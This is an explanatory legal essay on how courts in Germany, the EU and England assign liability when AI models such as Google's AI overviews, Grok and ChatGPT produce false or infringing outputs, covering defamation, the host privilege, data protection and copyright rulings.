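# How courts outside the United States might assign liability for AI model outputs

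## The parties, the harms and the legal routes

Liability for AI outputs concerns who is legally responsible when a model produces text, an image or other content that harms someone. An output may present a falsehood as fact (a hallucination) and damage a person's reputation, health or finances. Few such cases have reached a court, so judges outside the United States work mostly with the older law of defamation, negligence, contract and manufacturers' liability for defective products. That law is hardest to apply to general-purpose AI developers, companies that train a model usable for many tasks and either offer it directly to the public or supply it to other businesses.

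### The supply chain

A finished AI service often has several companies behind it. The developer trains the model. An application developer builds a product on top, writing standing instructions for the model, connecting it to data and sometimes fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a particular job. A deployer puts the product in front of its own customers or the public. A user types in a question, and the answer may affect an outsider who has never touched the service. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led body that issued a non-binding statement on AI harms under English law in July 2026, also counts data providers and hosting suppliers among the participants, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

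These are roles, and one company may hold several. When Google answers a search query with its own model, it is developer, application developer and deployer at once. The EU's AI Act allows for this. Its definition of a "downstream provider" covers a company that builds an AI model into a system, whether the model is its own or comes from another company under contract (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes three common arrangements: a company builds the whole system in-house, builds on another firm's model through a programming interface, or has a supplier build or fine-tune a system for it. In one of Brown's examples, the maker of a tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer buys a voice-recognition model from a second company and sells the tool to a hospital, which uses it on patients. The hospital deals with the patients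 but may be unable to fix a fault in a model it neither built nor chose.

Most rulings so far concern companies that both build the model and run the service, so the liability of a developer that only supplies the model is much less tested. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reason to expect that such a developer would be harder to sue. In most legal systems, foreseeability limits what a defendant must pay for, and the maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses. The maker of a tool for screening job applicants, by contrast, knows its purpose and can foresee how it might go wrong. The paper compares makers of general-purpose models to telephone makers, whom nobody holds liable for crimes that people plan over the phone.

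The comparison is weaker for false outputs than for criminal misuse, because a model composes its answer, whereas a telephone does not compose the conversation. No developer could predict a particular falsehood about a particular person, but the general problem is well known. Wang and colleagues themselves observe that these models regularly fabricate plausible falsehoods. How much this helps a claimant depends on how specifically a court describes the harm that the developer had to foresee.

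They also point to a problem of proof. An expert can remove and examine a brake that a carmaker bought from a supplier, but once a second company has fine-tuned a model and built it into an application, nobody can cleanly separate the original model's contribution from the later changes, and a court has to reconstruct who altered what. They think this should not exempt the developer from liability, because the developer keeps access to the core of the system and is one of the few suppliers on whom everyone downstream depends.

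### The basic legal concepts

Tort law, which many civil-law systems call delict, covers wrongs between people who need not have a contract with each other. Most tort liability is based on fault, so the claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take the care the law requires and that this failure caused the damage. Negligence is the usual form of fault liability in common-law countries. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, so a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by its defective product, however careful it was. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

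A successful claimant may get money (damages) or a court order to do or stop doing something (an injunction). The conditions for the two can differ. In German law, a person can demand that someone stop an unlawful infringement without proving fault, but damages generally require proof of fault. A developer might therefore have to suppress a false output even if no one has shown that the developer was careless.

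Many countries give special protection to intermediaries, which are services that carry, store or help users find content made by others. The EU's host privilege frees a hosting service from liability for its users' content unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to act. An AI developer can invoke such a rule only if the model's output counts as someone else's content, which is hard to argue when the model has just generated the text.

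### Three victims

The discussion below uses one example. An assistant built on a general-purpose model answers questions from the public, and three of its answers are false. It tells one user that a man who has never used the service is a fraudster. It gives a second user the wrong dose of a drug, and he takes it and is injured. It gives a third user wrong tax advice, and she loses money. In one version, the developer runs the assistant itself, and in the other, it only supplies the model to a separate deployer that runs the assistant.

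The outsider has no contract with anyone involved, so he would turn first to defamation law in England or Canada, and in Germany to the rights that protect personality and reputation. He most urgently needs an injunction, because each new user who asks about him may get the same answer. In a very similar case that Techdirt covered in July 2026, Google's AI-generated search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, and the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. Google both built the model and displayed the text. If it had only supplied the model to another search company, the publishers would have had to explain why the supplier, as well as the company showing the summary, was responsible for the words.

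The injured user has suffered the kind of harm that product liability is meant to cover. In the EU he would start with a product liability claim, because he need not prove that anyone was careless and the new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. In England he would more likely sue in negligence, because strict product liability currently covers AI only inside physical goods such as robots, according to Whittaker's summary of the UKJT statement. Under either rule, he would find it easier to claim against the company whose assistant he used than against a supplier he may not be able to identify.

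The taxpayer is in the weakest position, although her loss may be the easiest to quantify. It is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from personal injury or property damage, and tort law in many countries compensates such losses only in limited circumstances. If she has a contract with the company that runs the assistant, she would look to that first, but its terms would probably limit what she can recover. In England, she could next claim for negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for a careless false statement on which someone relies. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* lists it among the routes for false chatbot statements that no contract covers. The outcome will usually depend on a condition Whittaker gives, that the defendant must have held the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf. A deployer with its name on the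 assistant meets this condition, but a developer whose model runs unseen behind another company's brand generally does not.

### Why American answers do not transfer

Two features of US law have no equally strong counterpart elsewhere. The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, whose key sentence Reason quotes in a discussion of chatbots. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Whether it covers text a model generates is unsettled. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects courts to distinguish between organising users' content and creating something new from it (*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, 2026), and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section as a congressman, thinks the immunity does not cover a company speaking through its own chatbot. The second feature is the First Amendment, under which a public figure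 suing for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses how the activist Robby Starbuck might meet that test in his suit against Google over statements by its AI tools. Google failed to have the case thrown out in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Courts in Munich or London apply neither rule, so an American developer that wins at home because of Section 230, or because a public figure could not prove malice, learns little about whether it would be liable abroad. An American ruling that Section 230 does not apply is no better a guide, because it removes a defence without deciding whether the developer did anything wrong.

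### The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive

For three years the EU had a plan to make fault claims over AI easier to prove. The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive*, published on 28 September 2022, addressed the difficulty victims face when a system is opaque and partly autonomous. Under ordinary fault rules, a victim must identify a careless act and show that it led to the damage. When an AI system stands between the two, finding out what went wrong may be impossible or cost more than the claim is worth. The European Parliament had asked in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, but the Commission chose a milder approach. Its proposal would have kept each country's definition of fault and changed only the rules of proof, in two ways.

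The first was access to evidence. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence it held about a high-risk AI system, the AI Act's category for systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring. The claimant had to show that the claim was plausible, and the court had to limit disclosure to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. If a defendant ignored the order, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, but the defendant could try to rebut that presumption.

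The second was a narrow presumption about causation. A claimant suing over an AI output must show that the defendant's fault led to the output and that the output led to the damage. Under the draft, the court would have presumed the first link, but only if the claimant established three things: the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and the output had caused the damage. A claim against a company that let a system operate outside its safe limits might meet the first two conditions, but a claim against one that had merely failed to file paperwork would not. The defendant could rebut the presumption.

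The draft directive would have given the man who took the wrong dose only modest help. A general assistant would often fall outside the high-risk category, in which case he could not have obtained the disclosure orders. The presumption could still have applied, but only if the court found it excessively difficult for him to prove the link himself. The draft would have helped him even less against a developer that only supplied the model, because its evidence rules focused on finished high-risk systems and the companies that provide or use them. A September 2024 study for the European Parliament identified this gap and proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI, according to the Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*.

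That extension was never adopted. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, saying it foresaw no agreement. The timing drew attention because US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American pressure may have played a part but argues that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary.

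The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, and some accounts, including Baker McKenzie (2026), treat that as the date of the withdrawal itself. The formal steps came later. The Commission dealt with the withdrawal at its meeting of 16 July 2025, and the notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). The Commission left open whether it would present a revised proposal or try another approach.

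In 2022 the European Commission warned that without common rules businesses would face 27 different liability regimes. In 2025 its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen argued instead that the proposed AI Liability Directive would itself have led to fragmented rules, as reported in IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument has some merit, because member states would have had to write the directive into their own law and could have kept rules more favourable to claimants. But withdrawing the directive did nothing to unify the 27 regimes.

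The EU did adopt the companion proposal, the new Product Liability Directive, in October 2024, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates certain kinds of damage, mainly to individuals, while the abandoned directive would have eased fault claims for any type of damage that national law recognises. The loss of the abandoned directive therefore matters most to the outsider and the taxpayer, who must rely on general national law and whatever help with proof a particular country's courts already give. The injured user can still use the Product Liability Directive.

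## Whether an AI answer is the provider's own statement under German and EU law

If an AI assistant falsely calls a man a fraudster, his claim depends first on whose statement that is, because the host privilege covers only other people's content. German courts have ruled on this question several times since September 2025, and they do not all agree.

### The protections in the Digital Services Act

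The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's regulation on online services, shields providers of three kinds of technical service from liability. Article 4 covers a "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, which is not liable for what it transmits if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the content. Article 5 covers caching, the automatic temporary copying that speeds up delivery. Article 6 contains the host privilege. Article 8 bars any general duty on these providers to monitor what they carry or store.

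All three DSA protections apply to information that a "recipient of the service" has provided. A model's answer generally does not meet that description, unlike a forum post. A search company has a better argument than a chatbot company, since its AI summaries draw on websites whose owners did supply the information. But the DSA does not assign search engines to any of the three articles, so their position was uncertain even before AI summaries were introduced.

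Article 6(4) also allows a court to order a host to end or prevent an infringement even when the host is not otherwise liable, so the protections matter most for damages. Whether a company must stop showing a false answer depends largely on national law, which in Germany means the law of disturbers.

### Direct and indirect disturbers

German courts derive the right to an injunction from section 1004 of the Civil Code, a rule about interference with property that they have extended to reputation and other personality rights. A direct disturber causes the infringement by its own conduct. An indirect disturber knowingly contributes to someone else's infringement despite having the legal power to prevent it. Neither has to be at fault, but courts hold an indirect disturber liable only if it has failed to carry out checks that they could reasonably expect of it. For online services, the duty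 to check usually begins with a complaint.

For search engines, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, asks whether the operator only makes other people's content findable or adopts it as its own. An operator adopts content if, to a reasonable average user, it visibly takes responsibility for that content. The court has told judges to be cautious about concluding that an operator has done so.

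In its 2018 search-engine ruling (VI ZR 489/16), the Federal Court of Justice treated Google's ordinary results as other people's content. It reasoned that nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten their existence. A search operator also has no contact with the people who wrote the pages and usually cannot investigate what they wrote. The operator therefore has to act only when it learns from a specific complaint of an infringement that is obvious at first glance.

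The 2013 autocomplete ruling (VI ZR 269/12) is closer to generative AI. A businessman objected that Google suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" to people who typed his name. The court held that Google was in principle responsible for these suggestions because its own software combined the words, but that Google had to act only once it knew of the possible infringement. A German court can therefore treat a machine's output as the company's own and still make the duty to intervene depend on notice.

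### The false overviews in Munich

The publishers' case against Google, mentioned above, tested these precedents. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May 2026 (26 O 869/26), the Regional Court Munich I described what users saw when they searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. On 20 and 26 January 2026, Google's AI overviews began by answering "yes", then listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers on what to do. They linked the publishers to unrelated companies. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning about another business, and it did not mention the publishers.

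The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February, both by post and by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overviews later changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

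Google argued that it was at most an indirect disturber, that it had received no notice of an obvious infringement, and that the offending text had since disappeared. The court rejected all three arguments. It held that the change in the text did not remove the risk of repetition, because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out its system repeating the claims. In German law such an undertaking normally has to carry a contractual penalty, so a company cannot end a dispute just by updating its model.

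### Why the Munich court treated the overview as Google's own content

The court gave two main reasons. First, the overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and added advice, rather than only displaying links and extracts. Second, and more importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No source connected the publishers to the other companies or accused them of frequently changing their names. Because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone controlled the algorithms, the court attributed the statements to Google as a direct disturber. Google therefore could not rely on the host privilege.

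The court then explained why the two older rulings did not help Google. People need search engines to cope with the volume of material online, but a list of links already meets that need, and an AI overview is optional. Google could also discover this kind of error without contacting the websites' authors, by comparing its own text with its sources. Autocomplete was different too, because it completes a user's question rather than answering it.

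Google also argued that sensible users can check the links and know that AI can be wrong. The court applied a rule from press law, under which a newspaper can be liable for a misleading headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overview was complete and understandable on its own and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to open every link to check it. The ruling leaves open how much a prominent warning would help. A warning might affect how readers understand the answer, but it would not change the court's finding that Google, rather than any website, had made the false connection.

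The court's treatment of opinions may matter for chatbots generally. German law protects opinions much more strongly than false statements of fact. The court classified the claim that a publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, but prohibited it because it rested on the invented connection with other companies. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than it would give a human critic's, since an algorithm had produced the text and nobody at Google held the view it expressed. Google had to show that factual claims damaging the publishers' reputation were probably true, and customer complaints on review sites were not enough.

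The court rejected some of the publishers' requests. It refused to ban a claim that they worked with a debt-collection company, because the claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers had not shown it was false. It also refused to ban an accusation that readers might infer but that neither overview contained.

### What Google has to do after a complaint

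The judgment is less clear about liability for an answer that nobody has complained about. A direct disturber is normally liable even without notice, but LG München I said it might be appropriate to require a check only after a complaint. It left the point open because the publishers had complained twice. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) described the ruling as making liability possible every time a summary contains an invented false claim. The judgment can be read that way, but the court did not have to decide the question.

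The court did decide that Google's duty after notice extends beyond obvious infringements. Google must compare the disputed answer with its sources, even if the falsehood is not apparent at first glance. German law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this may matter more to search companies than whether the overview counts as their own content. A company used to removing only clear violations would have to investigate many more complaints.

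The court justified the wider duty by saying that some victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious falsehoods could not sue Google either. This is a good reason to drop the requirement that a violation be obvious, but a weaker reason to impose liability before any complaint, since a victim who can get a proper check by complaining has a remedy, though a late one.

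If Google repeats the prohibited claims, a court can fine it up to €250,000 for each breach. The money would go to the state. The publishers did not seek damages in these proceedings, so the court had no reason to decide whether Google had been careless.

Tech Times reported on 12 June 2026 that Google would appeal. As of August, Bavaria's official case-law database listed no appeal docket. An appeal would go to the Higher Regional Court in Munich and end there, because German procedure does not allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in interim injunction cases. The Federal Court of Justice could consider the publishers' dispute only if the parties also litigated it in full proceedings.

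### Other German rulings on false answers

A court in Aachen has since followed Munich. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had been a senior physician and professor at a university hospital. Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation instead of placing a summary above search results, produced an answer stating that his employer had suspended him, that he had a criminal conviction and that he had been involved in several employment cases. All of this concerned a different former professor. The doctor complained on 28 August 2026, the day a colleague told him about the answer, but Google declined to act, and a warning from his lawyer in September also failed. On 24 September the Regional Court Aachen prohibited three versions of the text (8 O 268/26).

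The Aachen court relied expressly on the Munich reasoning, but it also stressed that Google knew of the error and had refused to act. The ruling adds support for liability after notice but does not settle whether a provider is liable before then. The judges thought Google could have discovered the mistake by presenting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That may have been true in this case, but it is a questionable general test, since a system that has confused two people may confuse them again when asked to check.

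A year earlier, on 23 September 2025, the Regional Court Hamburg granted the campaign group Campact an interim order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had made a false claim about Campact's funding on the social network X (324 O 461/25). The court applied the same personality rights as Munich later did, and the fact that a machine had written the post did not relieve xAI of responsibility. The case was easier than one about a private chat because Grok's account had published the statement under the name of xAI's own product.

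The Regional Court Frankfurt considered the matter under competition law (2-06 O 271/25). Plastic surgeons complained about an AI overview on penis enlargement and argued that Google was abusing its dominant position in search. As PPC Land reported, the court dismissed their application on 10 September 2025 because the overview was not false when read as a whole. It accepted, however, that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, partly because users who find an answer at the top of the page are less likely to visit the websites below. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* also presents the ruling as opening an antitrust route for companies. That route is available only against a dominant company, so it would be of little use against a small developer. The court's remarks about false answers also did not decide the case.

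On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court Hamm held a medical practice responsible under unfair-competition law for its chatbot's answers (4 UKl 3/25) and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. This is the clearest German example of liability for a deployer, since a medical practice does not train language models. It also offers the best chance of an early ruling from the Federal Court of Justice, because the other cases on false answers were interim proceedings, which cannot reach that court. An appeal might still leave the Munich question unanswered, because a business that uses a chatbot to deal with its customers is plainly speaking for commercial purposes, whereas a search company can at least argue that it is reporting what others have written.

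Vetrugno thinks these decisions converge on the principle that a company is responsible for the generative system it places between itself and the public. They point in that direction, but the surgeons lost in Frankfurt, and the courts applied different statutes. His list also omits a judgment in which a Berlin court described AI search in nearly opposite terms.

### Berlin's view of the same product

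Four days after the Munich judgment, the Regional Court Berlin II rejected a perfume company's application against Google (52 O 62/26). Users had asked Google for "fragrance twins", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known ones (LG Berlin II, 2026). Google's AI overviews and AI Mode named imitations of the company's brands and linked to their sellers. The company argued that Google was infringing its trade marks and competing unfairly.

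Under trade mark law, the company had to meet a harder test than the publishers had faced. The case law of the EU Court of Justice says that a defendant infringes a mark only if the defendant itself uses the sign. This requires active conduct, control over the use, and use of the sign in the defendant's own commercial communication. An online marketplace does not necessarily use a mark when its sellers do. Google does not use a mark by letting advertisers choose it as a search keyword, even though they pay for the service. The Berlin court applied these principles and found that users had no reason to connect Google's business with the perfumes in its answers.

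The unfair-competition claim failed for a separate reason. The perfume company could sue only as a competitor, and Google sells neither perfume nor a substitute for it. Any extra sales for the imitators were a side effect of the search service. The company had not shown that the AI favoured Google's advertisers. Advertisements sometimes appeared above the overview but were not part of its text.

These rules explain most of the difference in outcome. A company can make a false statement about someone without using a trade mark in its own advertising, and a victim of defamation need not be a competitor. The facts also differed, since the AI in the Munich case had invented a connection that no source supported, whereas the Berlin overviews summarised websites that did compare the perfumes. The perfume company also expressly told the court that it was not complaining about inaction after notice,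 so the Berlin judges did not need to consider the duty that the Munich court found Google had breached.

The courts, however, described the same product in ways that are hard to reconcile. The Berlin court thought that an average user recognises an AI overview as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content, even if the AI does not refer expressly to its sources. The Munich court thought that users take the overview as a complete answer. The Berlin court found that the content depended on what third parties had published and that Google did not steer it, while the Munich court attributed the content to Google because Google controlled the algorithms. The Berlin court also said in general terms that Google does not adopt the summaries as its own, the same phrase courts use to distinguish direct from indirect disturbers.

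A later court could follow both judgments by treating a faithful summary as a search result and an invented claim as the company's own statement. That would fit the reason the Munich court gave most weight. It would also match how the systems work, since websites supply the material but the model can introduce a false connection when combining it. But it would not fit all of the Munich court's reasoning, because the court also relied on the overview's wording and structure, which an accurate summary shares.

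Grünecker prefers the Berlin court's account and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could lead companies to suppress too much. The firm cites an EU code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat developers as having authored everything their models produce. This is weak evidence about civil liability, because a transparency code need not decide who is liable for a defamatory sentence. The concern about suppression is stronger, but a duty to check after notice would partly address it. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's comparison, treats the cases as raising essentially the same question despite their different facts. They do raise the same question about how users see an overview, but the Berlin judgment does not give Google general immunity for false statements about people.

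### Who answers for reproduced song lyrics

Copyright law has produced a more direct ruling on whether the user or the AI company is responsible for an answer. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over nine well-known German songs. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), is dated 11 November 2025. A different chamber of the same court later ruled on Google's overviews. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a particular song were, using models 4 and 4o without a web search. The answers reproduced much of the text, with some changes.

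The court held OpenAI's companies responsible for these outputs because they controlled the infringing act. They had trained the models on the lyrics, and the models determined what the answers contained. Control can pass to a user who provokes an infringing output, but not to one who asks an ordinary question. Some of GEMA's tests used custom chatbots instructed to act as experts in song lyrics, and the court's order covered those answers too.

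This distinction could be useful in defamation cases. If a user asks an assistant whether a man is honest and it invents a fraud allegation, the user has not provoked the allegation. A user who tells the assistant to write a false accusation, and then publishes it, is much more plausibly its author. Many prompts fall between these examples, and the court's headnote gives no precise test for them.

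The court also held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics. Text spread across the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, still counted as a copy if a prompt could reproduce it. The order therefore prohibited copying in the model as well as in the answers, and the court declared OpenAI's companies liable for damages still to be calculated. In this respect GEMA won more than the publishers did against Google, though in a different field of law and after full proceedings.

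The ruling is not final. Förster (2026), a law professor, listed the appeal as pending in April 2026 (Higher Regional Court of Munich, 6 U 3662/25 e). The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) may change the basis for the decision in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), a Hungarian case about a chatbot that displayed text partly identical to a press publisher's website. According to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the Hungarian court also asks whether such a reproduction counts as the chatbot provider's own when a user's instruction prompted it. Digital Policy Alert records a hearing on 10 March 2026 and a later opinion by Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, which does not bind the Court.

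### Data protection as a way around the host privilege

The EU Court of Justice's *Russmedia* ruling (C-492/23) of 2 December 2025 did not involve AI, but it may further weaken the host privilege where individuals are concerned. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds website that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

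Removing content promptly is normally enough to keep the host privilege. But the Court held that the operator was also a controller under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), meaning a party that decides why and how personal data is processed. Before publication, it therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, and check whether the advertiser was the person concerned or had that person's explicit consent. If not, it generally had to refuse the advertisement. It also had to take security measures against copying. The host privilege did not excuse a breach of these duties.

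The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. The Munich publishers could not rely on it because they were companies, and the GDPR protects human beings. The Aachen doctor and the man in the running example could try. Google could not use the host privilege against such a claim, even if a court accepted the Berlin court's view that an AI overview consists of other people's content.

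It is uncertain how far the duty to check in advance would extend to AI. An advertising site can hold back a post and ask who submitted it, but a model produces its answer within seconds, and there is no advertiser to identify. The *Russmedia* duties also concerned especially sensitive data, which would include a false claim about someone's health but normally not an accusation of dishonest business practices. The GDPR has a separate rule for data about criminal convictions and offences, which might matter to someone like the Aachen doctor. *Russmedia* is therefore stronger support for the view that the host privilege does not displace data protection law than for requiring approval of every AI answer before a user sees it.

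### Developers that only license their models

Google, xAI and OpenAI each offer their own models to the public, so none of these courts had to distinguish the developer from the company running the service. A developer might instead license its model to a German business, which offers the assistant under its own name and connects it to its own documents. If that assistant calls someone a fraudster, the business is the obvious direct disturber, because it chose to offer the assistant and users would see the answer as coming from the business. The Hamm ruling supports this, since the medical practice could not pass responsibility to the chatbot's supplier.

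The Munich court's reasoning about control also gives the claimant some help against the developer. Google was liable partly because it alone could influence the algorithms, and a developer that licenses its model usually has more influence over it than the customer does. But the court relied on that control together with the fact that Google offered the AI to users. It also referred to Google as a provider under the AI Act, a term that covers suppliers of general-purpose models as well as finished systems. That reference does not settle whether the developer is liable, because the court had already held that the Act did not govern the publishers' claim, and developing a model is different from making a particular statement.

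The gap in protection is also smaller when a deployer offers the developer's model to the public, because the victim can obtain an injunction against the business whose assistant made the claim. The gap widens again if hundreds of businesses use the same model and many of their assistants repeat the same falsehood. The victim would then have to find and pursue each business, although one change by the developer might solve most of the problem.

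Liability as an indirect disturber would fit better here. The developer contributes to the infringement by supplying the model, and a specific complaint could trigger a duty to investigate. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could then filter outputs about a named person or correct the model for all its customers, but one that has released the model for download cannot force anyone to install a correction. It may also be unable to make the comparison the Munich court required, because the documents behind the answer belong to the deployer or because the model answered from its training alone. No German court has yet imposed this duty to investigate on a developer that only supplies a model.

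Data protection law would not easily close this gap. A developer that never receives the deployer's questions or answers has a good argument that it does not control that processing, although it may still be a controller for the personal data it used to train the model.

A pure supplier is most exposed under copyright law. If the GEMA ruling survives the appeal, a model can contain infringing copies before any user asks a question. The court also prohibited OpenAI's companies from having third parties make such copies, which could matter when a licensee installs the model on its own servers in Germany. The reasoning about copies inside the model does not apply well to false statements about people, because a song lyric was in the training data and can still be recovered from the model, while an invented fraud allegation is usually created only when the model answers a question.

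## Defamation and safe harbours in England, Australia, India and Brazil

Common-law courts ask whether the company published the false answer, which can be an easier test to meet than the German test of whether the answer is the company's own statement. In defamation law, publishing means communicating the words to someone other than the person they are about. Everyone who takes part in the communication may be a publisher, so a reporter, editor, printer and newsagent can all be sued over the same article, although the printer and newsagent have defences that the reporter lacks.

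### Publication when nobody wrote the words

When an AI model generates a false allegation of fraud, no human has written the sentence, and often nobody at the company reads it before the user does. English law does not treat the AI as a person, so the claimant cannot sue it, and the company cannot be vicariously liable for it in the way an employer is for an employee's wrongs. The claimant has to point to something the company itself did, such as building the system or making its answers available to the public.

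The man in the running example must also show that the assistant's statement that he is a "fraudster" reached someone else. If only he saw it, after asking about himself, nobody has yet defamed him. Showing that others saw it is harder with private chats than with a summary at the top of a popular search.

The English precedent most helpful to AI companies is *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009). The High Court held that Google did not publish a search extract calling a training company's courses a scam, because software had picked the words from another website without any human input. Google did not become a publisher even after the company complained, since it could not simply take the words down as a website host could, and a different search might bring them back. Brabners' *3 potential ways generative AI could lead to defamation claims* says commentators now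 ask whether AI providers play a more active part than a search engine. They have good reason to ask, because the training company could in principle sue the person who wrote the words in the 2009 extract, whereas an allegation invented by an AI model has no human author. The lack of an author also troubled the Munich court.

English judges have put more weight on notice in cases about hosted content. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal thought Google had arguably become a publisher of comments on its blogging platform by leaving them up after a complaint.

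### The UKJT's change of test

The UKJT revised its view of publication during 2026. In its draft statement, it distinguished primary publishers, who create defamatory material, from secondary publishers, who spread what others created. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT questioned in the draft whether the creator of an autonomous system could be a primary publisher of its output, or was more likely to be a secondary publisher with statutory protection. This division suits AI badly because it could have given a company a distributor's protection for words that no author had supplied.

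Under the final statement, liability depends instead on whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. According to the statement, this is highly fact-specific, but liability is more likely if someone reviews the output before publication or if a business deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its work.

No court has to follow the statement, but judges will probably take it seriously. 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published* notes that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England, chairs the UKJT, and that Richard Munden of 5RB, a barristers' chambers specialising in media law, helped draft the statement.

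The test is easiest to apply to a business that posts AI text. A website that lets a model write and post news reports has chosen to publish whatever the model produces, and Slaughter and May treat liability for such "robo-journalism" as straightforward. Whittaker, who sat on the statement's expert group, says such businesses will most likely be liable as commercial publishers. Skipping human review does little to protect them. A person who reviews the text is liable as an editor, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), but a business that posts it unread has still participated in publishing it.

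The case is slightly harder against a deployer whose assistant answers one user at a time, because the deployer may argue that a private answer is not a statement "to the public". That objection has limited force, because communication to a single third party has always been enough for publication and the deployer set up the assistant to answer people.

An application developer's legal position depends on what its product does. If the product compiles profiles of named people and posts them automatically, the developer has helped to produce and release every profile. If it only drafts text for a customer to read and publish, the developer looks more like the maker of a word processor, although its product, unlike a word processor, supplies the allegations.

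*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the UKJT's suggestion that a developer might be a publisher even if it has only licensed its model, provided it has enough practical ability to prevent further publication. This resembles the reasoning about hosts in *Tamiz*. It would matter mainly to developers that run the model on their own servers and can still filter its answers. But the ability to prevent publication seems too broad a test on its own, since a telephone company can disconnect a caller. A court would probably also want proof that the developer knew about the falsehood and did nothing. Even then, the developer could make Google's 2009 argument that a filter may block one wording and miss another.

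### Serious harm and the English defences

Under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A business must show serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the statement's actual effect as well as on the meaning of the words. A fraud allegation may therefore meet the test if the claimant's bank reads it, but not if the only reader is a sceptical friend.

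Enyo Law says a clear notice that text is AI-generated and may contain hallucinations can affect both what a statement means and whether it does serious harm. A general disclaimer should count for less when the reader plainly believed the answer, because the reader can't tell from it which answers are wrong.

If the claimant passes the threshold, the ordinary defences offer the defendant little help with a hallucination. Rosalind English (2025), in *AI liability in defamation Part 2*, argues that truth, honest opinion and public interest are unlikely to succeed because an AI cannot prove that it believed anything. This is right about honest opinion, which fails if the defendant did not hold the opinion, and about public interest, which requires a reasonable belief that publication served the public interest. Truth, however, does not depend on belief. A company can rely on it whenever it can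 prove the allegation substantially true, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and the defence fails for a hallucination because the allegation is false. Human review makes the reviewer an editor, but it may also supply the belief that, in the UKJT's view, several defences require.

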